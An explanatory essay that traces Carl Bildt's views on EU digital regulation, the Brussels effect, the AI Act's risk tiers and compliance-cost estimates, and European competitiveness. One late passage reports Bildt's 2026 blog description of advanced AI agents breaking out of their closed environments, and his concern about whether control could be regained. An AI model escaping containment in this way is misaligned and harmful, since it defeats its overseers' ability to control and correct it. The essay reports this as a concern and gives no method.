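# Carl Bildt on the EU AI Act, European technology regulation and competitiveness

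## Who Carl Bildt is and how he came to write about European technology policy

Carl Bildt is a Swedish politician and diplomat who has argued for more than a decade about how the European Union should regulate digital technology and why European technology firms so often trail American ones. He was Sweden's prime minister from 1991 to 1994 and its foreign minister from 2006 to 2014, and he came to the subject through trade, diplomacy and European integration rather than through engineering or law. He has written mostly about the EU's digital rules as a whole and Europe's place between the United States and China, and comparatively little about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

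His government negotiated and signed Sweden's accession to the EU, which took effect in January 1995, a few months after he lost office. In its three years in office, it also liberalised the Swedish economy and modernised the welfare system, according to *Carl Bildt*, his biography on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech. Bildt took an early interest in the internet, and in February 1994 he and Bill Clinton probably became the first heads of government to exchange emails. ECFR's *Carl Bildt* lists his subsequent posts in the Balkans as an envoy of the EU and the United Nations, co-chair of the Dayton peace conference and high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina. Technology policy was a sideline. He advised ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names, and later chaired an international commission on internet governance.

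Bildt still co-chairs the council of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank with offices in several European capitals. European Forum Alpbach's *Carl Bildt*, a speaker page for its 2026 conference, lists that post and his role as senior adviser to Wallenberg Investments, which manages holdings for the foundations of Sweden's best-known industrial family. RAND's *Board of Trustees* lists him as a trustee of the American policy research institute, and its *Impact and Innovation Board* lists him among the advisers to its European arm. Inside Global Tech still describes him as chair of the internet commission, but ECFR lists that as a past role, and the commission delivered its final report in 2016.

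Bildt's work for the law firm Covington & Burling bears more directly on how to read him. The American firm has a large regulatory practice and lists him as a non-lawyer member of its public policy group who advises clients. Some of his texts on EU rules appeared on the firm's blogs, including the EU instalment of a series on AI policy around the world, published under his name on Inside Global Tech. The firm has a commercial reason to publish about regulation, because it advises companies on it, but no obvious reason to publish against it, because complicated law brings lawyers work. The affiliation doesn't make the texts wrong, but they are the firm's publications as well as his, so the pieces he signed alone deserve more weight as evidence of his own views.

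### The internet commission

The fullest record of Bildt's early views on internet policy is *One Internet* (2016), the report of the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which he signed as chair. Two think tanks, the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada and Chatham House in London, launched the commission in January 2014, some months after Edward Snowden exposed the scale of American and British online surveillance. When the report came out, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, pointed out that the commission was not an official body, despite its important-sounding name. Its 29 invited members included the political scientist Joseph Nye, the former US homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff and Marietje Schaake, then a Dutch member of the European Parliament. All the members supported the report as a whole, but not all agreed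 with every detail, so it is fairer to attribute its general line to Bildt than to treat any single recommendation as his personal opinion.

The members worried most that the internet would split along national borders. Bildt himself said in a statement carried by Intermedia (2016) that the internet was "at a crossroads" and that the risk of its breaking apart was real. The internet commission described a future in which governments turn to trade barriers, censorship and data localisation, meaning laws that make firms keep data on servers inside the country. It put the possible cost at more than 1% of national output a year, over 4% of domestic investment and almost 2% of exports. These figures are projections for a scenario, offered by people who were arguing a case, so they are better evidence of how seriously the members took the danger than of the size of the losses.

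The argument against data localisation does not depend on those numbers, however. Many governments wanted it as a shield against foreign spies. The members replied that a spy can plant malware on a server wherever it stands, or intercept data on its way through another country, whereas keeping data at home makes it easier for the home government to watch its own citizens. They accepted that a state may want its sensitive official records on its own soil. Beyond such cases, they asked policy makers to avoid location rules that would undermine the internet's open and distributed design. They also suggested working on the cause: if states respected the privacy of foreigners' data, there would be less demand for localisation. Their example was the Privacy Shield, which the United States and the EU were then negotiating to replace Safe Harbour, an older arrangement for transferring personal data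 that the EU's Court of Justice had struck down in 2015. (In 2020 the court struck down the Privacy Shield as well.)

When the internet commission called "Internet sovereignty" a "misguided vision", it was criticising states that put up borders in cyberspace to restrict the flow of information. The phrase could easily be misused as an argument against digital sovereignty, the later European aim of being able to decide about and rely on digital technology without depending on foreign firms or governments. Someone could agree with the commission in 2016 and still worry, ten years later, about who owns Europe's data centres.

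The members also wanted governments to regulate the industry. They urged states that lacked a comprehensive data protection law, or an authority with the power to enforce it, to create them. They asked regulators to demand transparency from the internet's main gatekeepers and to stop them from discriminating arbitrarily, for example by slowing down a rival's service to favour their own. They wanted manufacturers to accept legal liability for the quality of their technology. The report also covers export controls, which are government limits on supplying goods, software or services to foreigners. The members were concerned about companies selling spyware to governments with dubious human rights records, and they wanted controls that took human rights into account without leaving security researchers unsure of what the law allowed.

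The members were much more hesitant about algorithms, the closest they came to regulating AI. They recognized that banks, insurers and employers were turning personal data into scores that could keep someone from getting a mortgage or a job, and that outsiders could not inspect the formulas. But making companies publish their algorithms seemed to them a poor answer. If Google disclosed exactly how it ranks pages, firms that sell better rankings would exploit this and the results would get worse for everyone. The internet commission suggested a weaker duty, which it called algorithmic verifiability. A company would disclose enough for others to assess the effects of its algorithm, but not the code. The members thought even this needed wide study before anyone recommended regulation, and they formally recommended only that governments, firms, civil society and technologists study the effects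 together. In passing, though, they suggested considering transparency requirements and human intervention wherever an automated decision could significantly harm people's lives or their economic and social rights. Five years later, the European Commission based its AI Act proposal on a very similar idea.

The internet commission also criticized existing European law. In 2014 the Court of Justice had ruled that people could ask Google to remove outdated or irrelevant personal information from the results of searches for their names. The commission objected that this left a private company, answerable only to its shareholders, to weigh privacy against the public's right to know. It also asked whether Google should have to remove the results in every territory it serves. Bildt would return to the broader issue of how far European rules should reach beyond Europe.

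### A market across the Atlantic

*Building a Transatlantic Digital Marketplace* appeared two months before the internet commission's report and set out a narrower, more commercial programme. It came from a task force that Bildt co-chaired with William Kennard, a former US ambassador to the EU, at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Inside Global Tech credits Bildt as a co-author, but the Atlantic Council names Tyson Barker, formerly of the Bertelsmann Foundation, as the author and Bildt as co-chair, which is probably more accurate.

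The EU was then trying to build a digital single market by removing the national differences that kept firms from selling online across its internal borders. The task force wanted to do something similar on an Atlantic scale. It set out twenty steps in five policy areas for the United States and the EU to begin before 2020, to create a common marketplace, encourage trust and keep the internet open as a "global commercial commons". One of the twenty was a standing EU–US High-level Digital Council, as Agence Europe's *20 Atlantic Council recommendations for integrated transatlantic market* (2016) reported from the launch in Brussels. The task force's preamble said that the transatlantic digital economy was working well on the whole, but that mutual suspicion and limited confidence stood in the way of the gains that more joint action could bring. If so, it was sensible to propose a permanent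 forum where the two sides could meet.

At the launch, Bildt also said that the EU was not doing enough to encourage investment and that this had led to productivity deficits, according to Agence Europe. A council with Washington would not solve that problem. His complaint was about competitiveness, meaning whether European firms can create, finance and sell technology that can compete on world markets, and in 2016 it was still secondary to the case for openness. He wanted data to cross borders freely and Europe and America to work out their differences over digital policy together, but over the following years the EU mostly wrote its rules by itself.

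### The European rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit, then amend the proposal and have to agree on a single text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but Parliament and the Council did not adopt it until 2024. The laws that matter most for Bildt's argument are all regulations, which bind people and companies in every member state directly, whereas a directive obliges each country to pass a law of its own. These regulations also bind foreign companies that serve people in the EU. This is one source of what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, in which EU rules become global because firms apply them everywhere and other governments copy them.

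The oldest of the four is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016, the same month that Bildt's task force presented its study. It has applied since May 2018. Organisations need a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to handle personal data. People can see the data held on them, correct it and in some cases have it erased, and they have some protection against fully automated decisions. Data may leave the EU only if the destination or the sender guarantees adequate protection, which is why the fate of Safe Harbour and its successor mattered so much to business. The GDPR is the kind of comprehensive law that the internet commission had wanted every state to have, although its transfer rules can obstruct the free flow of data that the commission's members valued.

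The Digital Markets Act of 2022 concerns competition. The European Commission designates the largest platforms as gatekeepers, mainly by turnover or market value and number of users, and these firms must follow a fixed list of rules. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's, or combine users' personal data from different services without their consent. Most of the designated firms are American. The word "gatekeeper" and the ban on self-preference resemble the internet commission's recommendation, but the Act is more prescriptive, since its obligations apply without regulators first having to prove harm in each case.

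Its companion, the Digital Services Act, also from 2022, deals with what people post and sell online. A company that hosts users' content is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it has to act. It must give people a way to report such material, explain its decisions to remove content and let users contest them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create for society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Bildt's internet commission had endorsed principles under which only a court order could oblige a host to remove content, whereas under the Act a sufficiently clear notice from an ordinary user can be enough to put the host's protection from liability at risk.

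Unlike all three, the AI Act imposes duties that depend largely on what someone uses a system for, so the same image-recognition technique can fall under the strictest rules or under none.

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Social scoring; mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases; emotion recognition at work or school, with narrow exceptions | Nobody may market or use the system for this in the EU |
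| High-risk | Screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit, safety parts of medical devices | Strict duties before and after the system goes on sale |
| Transparency-only | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content |
| Minimal-risk | Spam filters, most video games | No specific duties |

Most of the Act's requirements, and most of the debate about it, concern high-risk systems, which are used where errors can seriously harm safety or rights. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves a purpose on a list that includes education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. A system on the list can be exempt if it does only a minor job, such as sorting incoming documents, and does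 not profile people. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that it is accurate and secure. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it.

This scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, because they can do many different tasks and their developers cannot know them all in advance. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for such models, but Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made the gap hard to overlook. Developers must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary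 of the training data. The Act waives part of the documentation for free and open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that these further duties apply once training has used more than 10^25 calculations.

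Both sets of duties can apply to one product. If a Swedish company uses an American model to build a tool for screening job applicants, the American developer is responsible for the model, the Swedish company is responsible for the tool as a high-risk system, and the employer who buys it must ensure that a competent person oversees it.

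## The 2020 warnings: the Brussels effect and a "digital emergency"

In February 2020 the European Commission presented a digital strategy that promised Europe "technological sovereignty". Allen (2021) notes in *European Sovereignty in the Digital Age* that the Commission meant Europe's ability to define "its own rules and values in the digital age". The Commission added that foreign companies would remain welcome if they met European standards. In an article about the strategy that month, Carl Bildt agreed that European rules often have influence well beyond Europe, but he warned that the EU could lose this influence by writing the wrong rules.

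Bildt's argument starts from the Brussels effect, in which a company saves compliance costs by building a service once, to EU rules, and selling that version everywhere. If the rules are too onerous or too protectionist, the saving disappears and the company does better to build a separate product for the EU. Bildt called the result a "great Brussels firewall", recalling the Great Firewall that China's government uses to block foreign websites. Europeans would get different versions of products from everyone else, and the Brussels effect would end.

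He also thought that a region without leading technology firms regulates technology less well. Europe looked short of such firms, with 11% of the unicorns (start-ups worth $1 billion or more) created since 2011, against 51% for the United States and 25% for China. Competitiveness had been a side issue for him in 2016, but by 2020 he saw it as a condition of Europe's influence over the world's rules.

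### Bradford's conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how the EU exports its standards without negotiating treaties or using international institutions. In her theory, this requires a large market, institutions with the capacity to regulate it, and the political will to make strict rules. The targets of the rules must also be unable to move away, which she calls inelasticity. Capital can leave for a country with lighter rules, but consumers mostly stay where they are, so a firm that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow the rules that protect them. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, meaning it isn't worthwhile for the firm to make a separate version for Europe.

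Bildt's firewall is what happens when non-divisibility fails. A firm that already complies in Europe will apply the European rule worldwide if that would cost it less, including lost sales and annoyed customers, than running a separate European version. If it would cost more, the firm splits the product. (If complying costs more than the European market brings in, the firm stays out of Europe altogether.) A more onerous rule usually raises the cost of applying it worldwide and may barely change the cost of a separate version, so Bildt's mechanism is sound. But strict rules don't always lead to a firewall, because some are very hard to confine to one region. A firm can also decide rule by rule, applying one EU rule worldwide and another only in Europe.

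His claim about leading firms is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a strong home industry is not among Bradford's conditions. In the Global Finance interview *How the European Union Rules the World*, she attributed the EU's strength to its large market of relatively wealthy consumers, its regulatory institutions and broad political support for protective rules, but acknowledged that economic power was gradually shifting to Asia. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, read her 2020 book as a counterpoint to what she considers a false story of European economic decline. The GDPR supports her theory, because the EU had few leading internet companies when it wrote that law, yet the law became the best-known example of the Brussels effect.

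Bildt's point is easier to defend as a claim about regulatory capacity. Officials who seldom meet the people building a technology may misjudge what it can do. The gap that ChatGPT exposed in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act could be an example, although hardly anyone, in Europe or elsewhere, foresaw how quickly general-purpose models would matter. Bradford teaches in New York, and Crum (2025) points out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that her 2023 book on digital regulation doesn't mention ChatGPT or any other large language model.

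The EU can also borrow expertise from abroad. Under the AI Act, industry takes the lead in turning the law's goals into technical standards, and foreign firms can join the bodies that write them. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, makes this point in a 2025 opinion piece for Competition Policy International, *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*. Bildt's unicorn figures count highly valued start-ups and don't measure the quality of anyone's laws, so they can't settle the matter.

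### The effect since 2020

The GDPR is still the best evidence that the Brussels effect exists. It inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, according to Crum. Meyers says more cautiously that several of the largest companies follow at least parts of the law everywhere. Even ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the EU's approach, accepts in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that governments around the world brought their privacy rules closer to Europe's. ITIF objects that the EU uses access to its market to coerce them, and that the people affected have no say. That is a serious complaint about legitimacy, but it only makes sense if the effect is strong.

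Hardware offers a simpler case. The EU required a common charger, and Apple began dropping its own iPhone connector worldwide.

Other EU decisions have produced the separate European products that Bildt feared, some of them long before 2020. Meyers mentions that Microsoft made versions of Windows without its own media player or browser after European antitrust cases, and that Google changed its listings of comparison shopping sites only in the EU. More recently, Meta introduced paid subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram only in Europe, as an alternative to targeted advertising. Meyers thinks the effect on customers helps explain why firms apply some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. A firm looks bad if it gives Europeans something people like and withholds it from everyone else, but it has good reason to keep a rule that annoys people inside Europe. He adds that the Microsoft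 and Google changes had very little take-up or made little difference to the businesses they were supposed to help.

Firms have also withheld services or brought them to Europe late. Meta delayed its social network Threads because the Digital Markets Act limited its use of data from Instagram. Apple at first withheld its AI features from EU users, but brought most of them to European iPhones in 2025. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. In January 2025, Meyers thought that such cases were becoming more common but that nobody could yet tell what they would cost the European economy. Delays are a milder problem than a permanent firewall, but they show that large firms will sometimes forgo European revenue for a while, which weakens the claim that they have no choice but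 to comply.

Allen, writing for Ireland's Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA), thought deliberate digital protectionism unlikely because firm majorities in both the Commission and the Council seemed to oppose it. He worried more that strict rules would have the same result by accident. After the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020, there was talk that some companies might suspend services in Europe because they could no longer be sure of moving data legally to the United States. Neither the GDPR nor American policy had aimed to cause such suspensions.

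The AI Act has so far had less influence on foreign governments than the GDPR. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, few other countries had followed Europe on AI by mid-2025 because of a view abroad that the EU had regulated too early. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, every EU member state and China supported a statement that echoed many of the Act's concerns. But the statement didn't cite the Act, as Crum notes, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

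Crum thinks the technology helps explain this. The GDPR built on long-established ideas about privacy, whereas AI brings a wide range of uncertain risks, from disinformation and job losses to autonomous weapons, and nobody knows yet which rules work best. He expects governments to try different approaches, watch one another's results and copy selectively, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. The EU would then be one influential regulator among several and would also learn from the others. Crum was assessing the Act's prospects a year after it entered into force, and he acknowledges that this was too early to measure its actual influence. If he is right, however, the Act's limited following among governments has little to do with Bildt's firewall, which depends on companies finding the rules too costly to apply elsewhere.

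### A watermark for the whole world

The AI Act has had at least one clear effect on what companies do outside Europe. It requires AI providers to mark the content their systems generate so that software can recognise it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, would do this wherever it offers Claude. The text watermark works through small choices of words. When a model could continue a sentence equally well with "overcast" or "grey", the choice normally depends on a random number. With the watermark, it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check a long enough text for the pattern.

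Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) confirms that the company introduced the watermark to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic applies the watermark everywhere "at launch" because it does not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region", and it is still evaluating other approaches. According to a later Anthropic help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the marking covers Anthropic's own products and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the company has extended it to many models it released before the duty took effect.

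Some observers doubt that Anthropic had to apply its watermark so widely. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, finds it hard to believe that a company able to watermark text can't restrict the watermark to European users, when websites routinely adapt to visitors' locations. He adds that Anthropic also marks text that a model has only translated or tidied up, which the EU's code of practice doesn't require. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka also asked why the company couldn't limit the mark to EU users, since adding it doesn't require training a separate model. Someone replied that a provider can't know, when a model writes a text, whether the text will end up in the EU. If so, watermarking text only for European users would miss some text that reaches the EU, and the product would be hard to divide by region.

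The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that transparency rules took effect in California in the same week, so the EU law may not be the only cause, although it is the only one Anthropic names in explaining the watermark. The case fits the comparison of costs well. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't change the quality or price of Claude's output, so using it outside Europe takes little engineering and has little effect on performance. But Masnick reports that many users were upset. If enough of them left, Anthropic would have a stronger reason to find a way to confine the mark to Europe. For now the watermark is an instance of the Brussels effect, though possibly a temporary one. It concerns one of the AI Act's lighter duties, so it doesn't show whether firms will apply the far heavier rules for high-risk systems worldwide.

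### The case that the effect endures

Meyers thinks that the EU's power over technology firms is safer than its slow growth suggests. Foreign firms care about how much a region buys from abroad, and the EU is the largest importer of services, with about 30% of the world total. Meta earns 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%. (Apple's figure flatters the EU, because the company counts India, the Middle East and Africa in its European segment.)

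Digital firms also have fewer alternatives to the European market than manufacturers do. A carmaker that finds European rules too strict can ship the same cars to another market. A social network is already available nearly everywhere and can add users at almost no cost, so if it leaves Europe, it loses the European revenue without freeing up anything to sell elsewhere. No other large democracy offers a rival set of rules, since the US Congress has been unable to agree even on a federal privacy law.

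These points answer Bildt's worry about home-grown firms fairly well, as none of them depends on where the technology comes from. But Meyers largely agrees with Bildt about the firewall. He warns the EU against demanding things that foreign countries can't deliver, such as cloud services "immune" to American law, and against rules that make products worse for their users. He also worries about the quality of EU laws. The EU has passed more than a hundred digital laws in recent years, often very quickly, and governments that once copied its laws as models of good drafting may stop. If the effect fades, he concludes, it will be the EU's own fault. Bildt had written much the same five years earlier, before the EU adopted most of those laws.

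### The "digital emergency"

Seven months after his article on the strategy, Bildt (2020) turned to Europe's technological weakness in *Europe's Digital Emergency*, which took issue with an upbeat speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Bildt thought the EU, which had just agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund, risked becoming complacent. The pandemic had moved much of daily life online, mostly onto American services, and the combined market value of the American technology giants now exceeded that of all the companies listed in Europe.

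His first example was mobile networks, which Europe had helped to launch. He cited a report from the European Round Table for Industry, a group of leaders of large European companies, which found the EU three years behind the United States in rolling out 4G and almost as far behind China. The EU was even further behind in building 5G base stations, although Ericsson and Nokia, two of the main suppliers, are European. Bildt expected 5G to transform manufacturing, design and health care, where Europe had traditionally been strong, and he saw a high risk that China would dominate them.

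He thought AI mattered even more and called Europe's situation in it "particularly grim". He cited a 2019 Center for Data Innovation comparison of the United States, China and the EU in six categories.

| Category | Leader in 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Talent | United States, with the EU close behind |
| Research | United States |
| Development | United States |
| Hardware | United States |
| Adoption | China |
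| Data | China |

Bildt's conclusion from the Center for Data Innovation's ranking had little to do with regulation, although the center belongs to ITIF, the critic of EU regulation. He argued that the EU, which was close to the lead in talent, lacked suitable institutions and leadership rather than capable people. In his view, "fractured, old-fashioned governance frameworks" were slowing down 5G, and too little money for basic research was holding back innovation. Without deep capital markets, European start-ups struggled to raise the money to grow, and richer American companies bought them up.

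The ranking fits this diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because it shows where Europe stood in 2019 and can't separate the effects of research budgets, capital markets and regulation. Bildt's start-up figures are better evidence. In February he put Europe's share of new unicorns at 11%. In September he cited an index of the ten largest unicorns, in which six were American, three Chinese and one Singaporean. The two counts measure different things, but a region that produces a fair number of valuable start-ups and none of the very largest may well have a problem with growth capital, as he said.

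Bildt didn't mention the GDPR or the Commission's plans for AI in the column. He wrote that it was "no use complaining" about Chinese state support or America's less-regulated markets, and that the companies that succeed would be those with innovative business models that deliver what customers want. He did blame governance for the slow arrival of 5G, and fragmented rules are a kind of regulatory problem, but he never argued that the EU could catch up mainly by regulating less. Anyone who cites the "digital emergency" as an attack on European tech regulation is reading later debates into the column, including the one about whether the AI Act holds back innovation.

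Bildt wanted Europe to declare a digital emergency, as the European Parliament had declared a climate emergency in late 2019. He argued that Europe would need digital industries to reach its other goals, including a green economy. His proposal was vague and did not specify capital market reforms, changes to telecoms law or a sum for research.

### Sovereignty or partnership

Bildt returned to the theme in a talk to the IIEA, *A Transatlantic Partnership for Europe’s Digital Future?*, which the institute published as an audio recording with a short summary. He most likely gave it in the spring of 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, since it was the third event in a series whose fourth, IIEA's *Digital Innovation in Europe* (2021), dates from 21 June. Google supported the series and had an interest in how Europeans thought about digital sovereignty, though this does not show that it influenced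 what Bildt said.

He told the institute that Europe was falling "rapidly and inexcusably" behind China and the United States. He said it might have to choose between working toward digital sovereignty, perhaps at the expense of its relations with important partners, and seeking a digital partnership across the Atlantic. The IIEA summary does not give his answer, but the title and the warning about partners suggest that he leaned toward partnership. So does his record, as he had backed a transatlantic digital market in 2016 and warned against protectionist rules in February 2020.

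Some European governments wanted both digital sovereignty and open markets. Allen recounts that in March 2021 the leaders of Germany, Denmark, Estonia and Finland wrote a letter calling on Europe to become digitally sovereign, while rejecting protectionism and asking for a strong transatlantic relationship. Sweden and seven other countries welcomed the letter a week later. For these governments, sovereignty meant building up European skills and avoiding dependence on a single supplier. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, told Europeans to use American products where these were better, as long as the companies followed European rules.

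Soon afterwards the EU and the United States set up a Trade and Technology Council, which resembled the standing digital council that Bildt's task force had recommended five years earlier. It did not become the lasting forum he had wanted. In January 2025 Meyers wrote that it had lost momentum and would probably not survive Donald Trump's second term. In 2026 an American restriction on AI models gave Europeans a new reason to ask how far they could rely on the United States.

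## The AI Act: control before capability?

Between his 2021 talk on digital sovereignty and his blog posts of 2026, Carl Bildt co-wrote one text that discusses the AI Act at some length. It is the article on the EU that opened Covington's *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy* (2023), written with Cecilia Malmström and Bart Szewczyk, two colleagues at the law firm. Malmström was the EU's trade commissioner until 2019 and had earlier served with Bildt in the Swedish government. Szewczyk had worked on policy planning at the US State Department and advised the Commission's in-house think tank. The article came out on 4 October 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act's final text. Much of it is a briefing for clients on who wanted what and when the rules might start to apply.

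The opinions come near the beginning of the paper, and some of them are other people's, so it helps to separate those from the paper's own. For example, the paper says that when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, "some viewed it" as putting the cart before the horse, because Europe was "seeking to excel at stop signs rather than producing cars". It doesn't name these critics.

| Point in the 2023 article | Whose view it is |
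| --- | --- |
| The Act puts control before capability, or stop signs before cars | Unnamed critics |
| EU rules could hamper the development of AI | Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace |
| Parliament's draft is "too stringent" | Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister |
| The Act may go too far | More than 150 European chief executives and technology experts |
| The real race is between the United States and China, and Europe is far behind | The authors |
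| Compliance may add up to 10% of a high-risk system's value | The authors |
| Policy has to balance control with capability, and risk with innovation | The authors |
| The EU's model will probably influence other important markets | The authors |

Bildt and his co-authors clearly had some sympathy with the critics. They went straight from the stop signs to Europe's technological lag, and they cited four sets of critics and no defender of the draft. But their position was mild. They didn't ask the EU to drop or delay the Act, and wrote only that Europe's future in AI would depend "at least to some degree" on its regulatory choices. They credited European policymakers with extensive technical and regulatory expertise, which is hard to reconcile with Bildt's warning in 2020 that a region without leading technology firms regulates less well. They also expected the Brussels effect to spread the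 Act's influence abroad, and didn't mention the firewall he had feared. Perhaps he had changed his mind, or perhaps the three advisers, writing for a law firm's clients, settled on a position they could all accept.

### What Bildt has written alone since 2023

Bildt appears to have written no later article or blog post by himself, in English or Swedish, that assesses the AI Act, though he may have commented on it in a newspaper column or on social media. The closest is a dismissive half-sentence in *Allra mest om AI och dess olika konsekvenser* (2026), a post on his Swedish blog, where he remarked that the Commission's AI initiatives had left few traces apart from "various regulations", without naming any law.

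Bildt didn't mention AI rules when he went through the EU's agenda in *Om EU-perspektiv från Bryssel, ICG-perspektiv från Haag och lite annat* (2026), written after two days of meetings in Brussels in the autumn. He covered the long-term budget, trade with China, enlargement, a new security strategy and Ukraine. On trade, he wrote that tariffs protect the old but seldom create the new, and hardly produce lasting competitiveness. His point was about tariffs, though a critic of the AI Act could say something similar about regulation.

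When Bildt did write about the dangers of AI in 2026, he worried about too little control. In *Om nya AI-risker, om en värld av AI och robotar* (2026), he described advanced AI agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot that had broken out of their closed environments. He asked whether people could regain control if a company failed to stop such a model, and found that hardly anyone had an answer. He wanted a global dialogue on AI safety, mainly between the United States and China but with a role for Europe. That November, after a board meeting at RAND, he reported in *Om AI och cybersäkerhet, mötet i Shenzhen, nervositet och spänning i närområdet* (2026) that experts feared safety work was falling behind the models. Two weeks later, in *Om dialoger i Doha, allt mer oro kring AI och säkerhet* (2026), he warned that the recent cyber incidents were only the beginning unless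 someone brought AI development under control.

None of these posts mentions the AI Act. But by 2026 Bildt was himself asking for some restrictions, which he wanted the two leading powers to agree on, so it is hard to treat the stop-sign remark as a summary of his outlook.

### Where the 10% comes from

The authors described the 10% as the sum of compliance, oversight and verification costs. The figure most likely comes from the impact assessment that the Commission published with its proposal. The Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and the cost of verifying that a system meets them at another 2–5%. The upper estimates add up to 10%.

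The Commission also gave an example, an average high-risk system worth €170,000.

| Cost | Amount | Share of €170,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting the requirements (provider) | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
| Verification (provider) | €3,000–7,500 | 1.8–4.4% |
| Human oversight (user, every year) | €5,000–8,000 | 2.9–4.7% |
| Total in the first year | €14,000–22,500 | 8.2–13.2% |

The provider's costs alone would be €9,000–14,500, or 5.3–8.5% of the system's value. If the first year of oversight is included, as the 2023 wording implies, 10% falls within the range rather than at its top. Oversight recurs, and five years of it would cost €25,000–40,000, bringing the total to 20–32% of the original price. This total overstates the burden, because the user gets five years of work out of the system, and a hospital or bank would have someone oversee an important system even without a law.

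The cost estimates depend heavily on what firms are assumed to do anyway. The think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared the underlying study for the Commission. They first calculated that a company that had done nothing beforehand would spend about €29,000, or 17% of the €170,000, to meet all the requirements. The Commission's figure is much lower because it accounts for the testing and documentation that many developers already do.

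Critics used the higher figure, 17%. The Center for Data Innovation, whose AI ranking Bildt had cited in 2020, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It also warned that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that the center had applied the 17% far too widely. The Commission expected only 5–15% of AI applications to count as high-risk, and the 17% was an estimate for a firm starting from nothing.

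CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right about this. If compliance costs 10% of the value of high-risk systems and these make up 5–15% of the market, the cost across all AI is about 0.5–1.5% of the market's value. The center's warning about small firms is harder to dismiss. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for design, testing and monitoring. CEPS and its partners estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000–330,000, more than the example system is worth. A large manufacturer of medical devices already has one and can spread the expense over many products, unlike a start-up whose only product is a tool for screening job applicants.

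The 10% is a fair rough average but a poor guide to the firms most likely to struggle. It is also a forecast, made for a draft that Parliament and the Council later changed. No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so nobody can check the estimate against real accounts.

### Does regulation hold Europe back?

The best-known document in this dispute is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy. Both sides cite it, with some justification. Draghi complained that Europe had about 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objected to the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models above a fixed threshold of computing power, which some leading models had already passed. But deregulation was only part of his programme. He also wanted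 additional investment of €750–800 billion a year and a more unified market.

Some politicians who shared these complaints also called for a delay. In June 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, called for a pause in the Act and described the EU's AI rules as confusing. He objected that the Act would start to apply before the common technical standards existed, so companies would have duties without knowing how to show they had met them. Kristersson leads the Moderate Party, which Bildt led until 1999, but this doesn't show whether Bildt agreed with him.

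In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Fredrik Erixon, a Swedish economist who heads the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argued for replacing the Act rather than pausing it. He noted that Draghi and the Danish government had also backed a pause, and he found two arguments for it reasonable. The first was that companies may not invest in a product if they don't know whether it will be legal, and extra time could produce clearer guidance. The second was that Europe had to catch up, which economies with muddled and restrictive rules rarely manage. But he thought a pause of a year or two would be far too short for either purpose, and that postponing a bad law wouldn't improve it. He also wanted the EU to review everything else that affects AI, including the GDPR's limits on the use of data.

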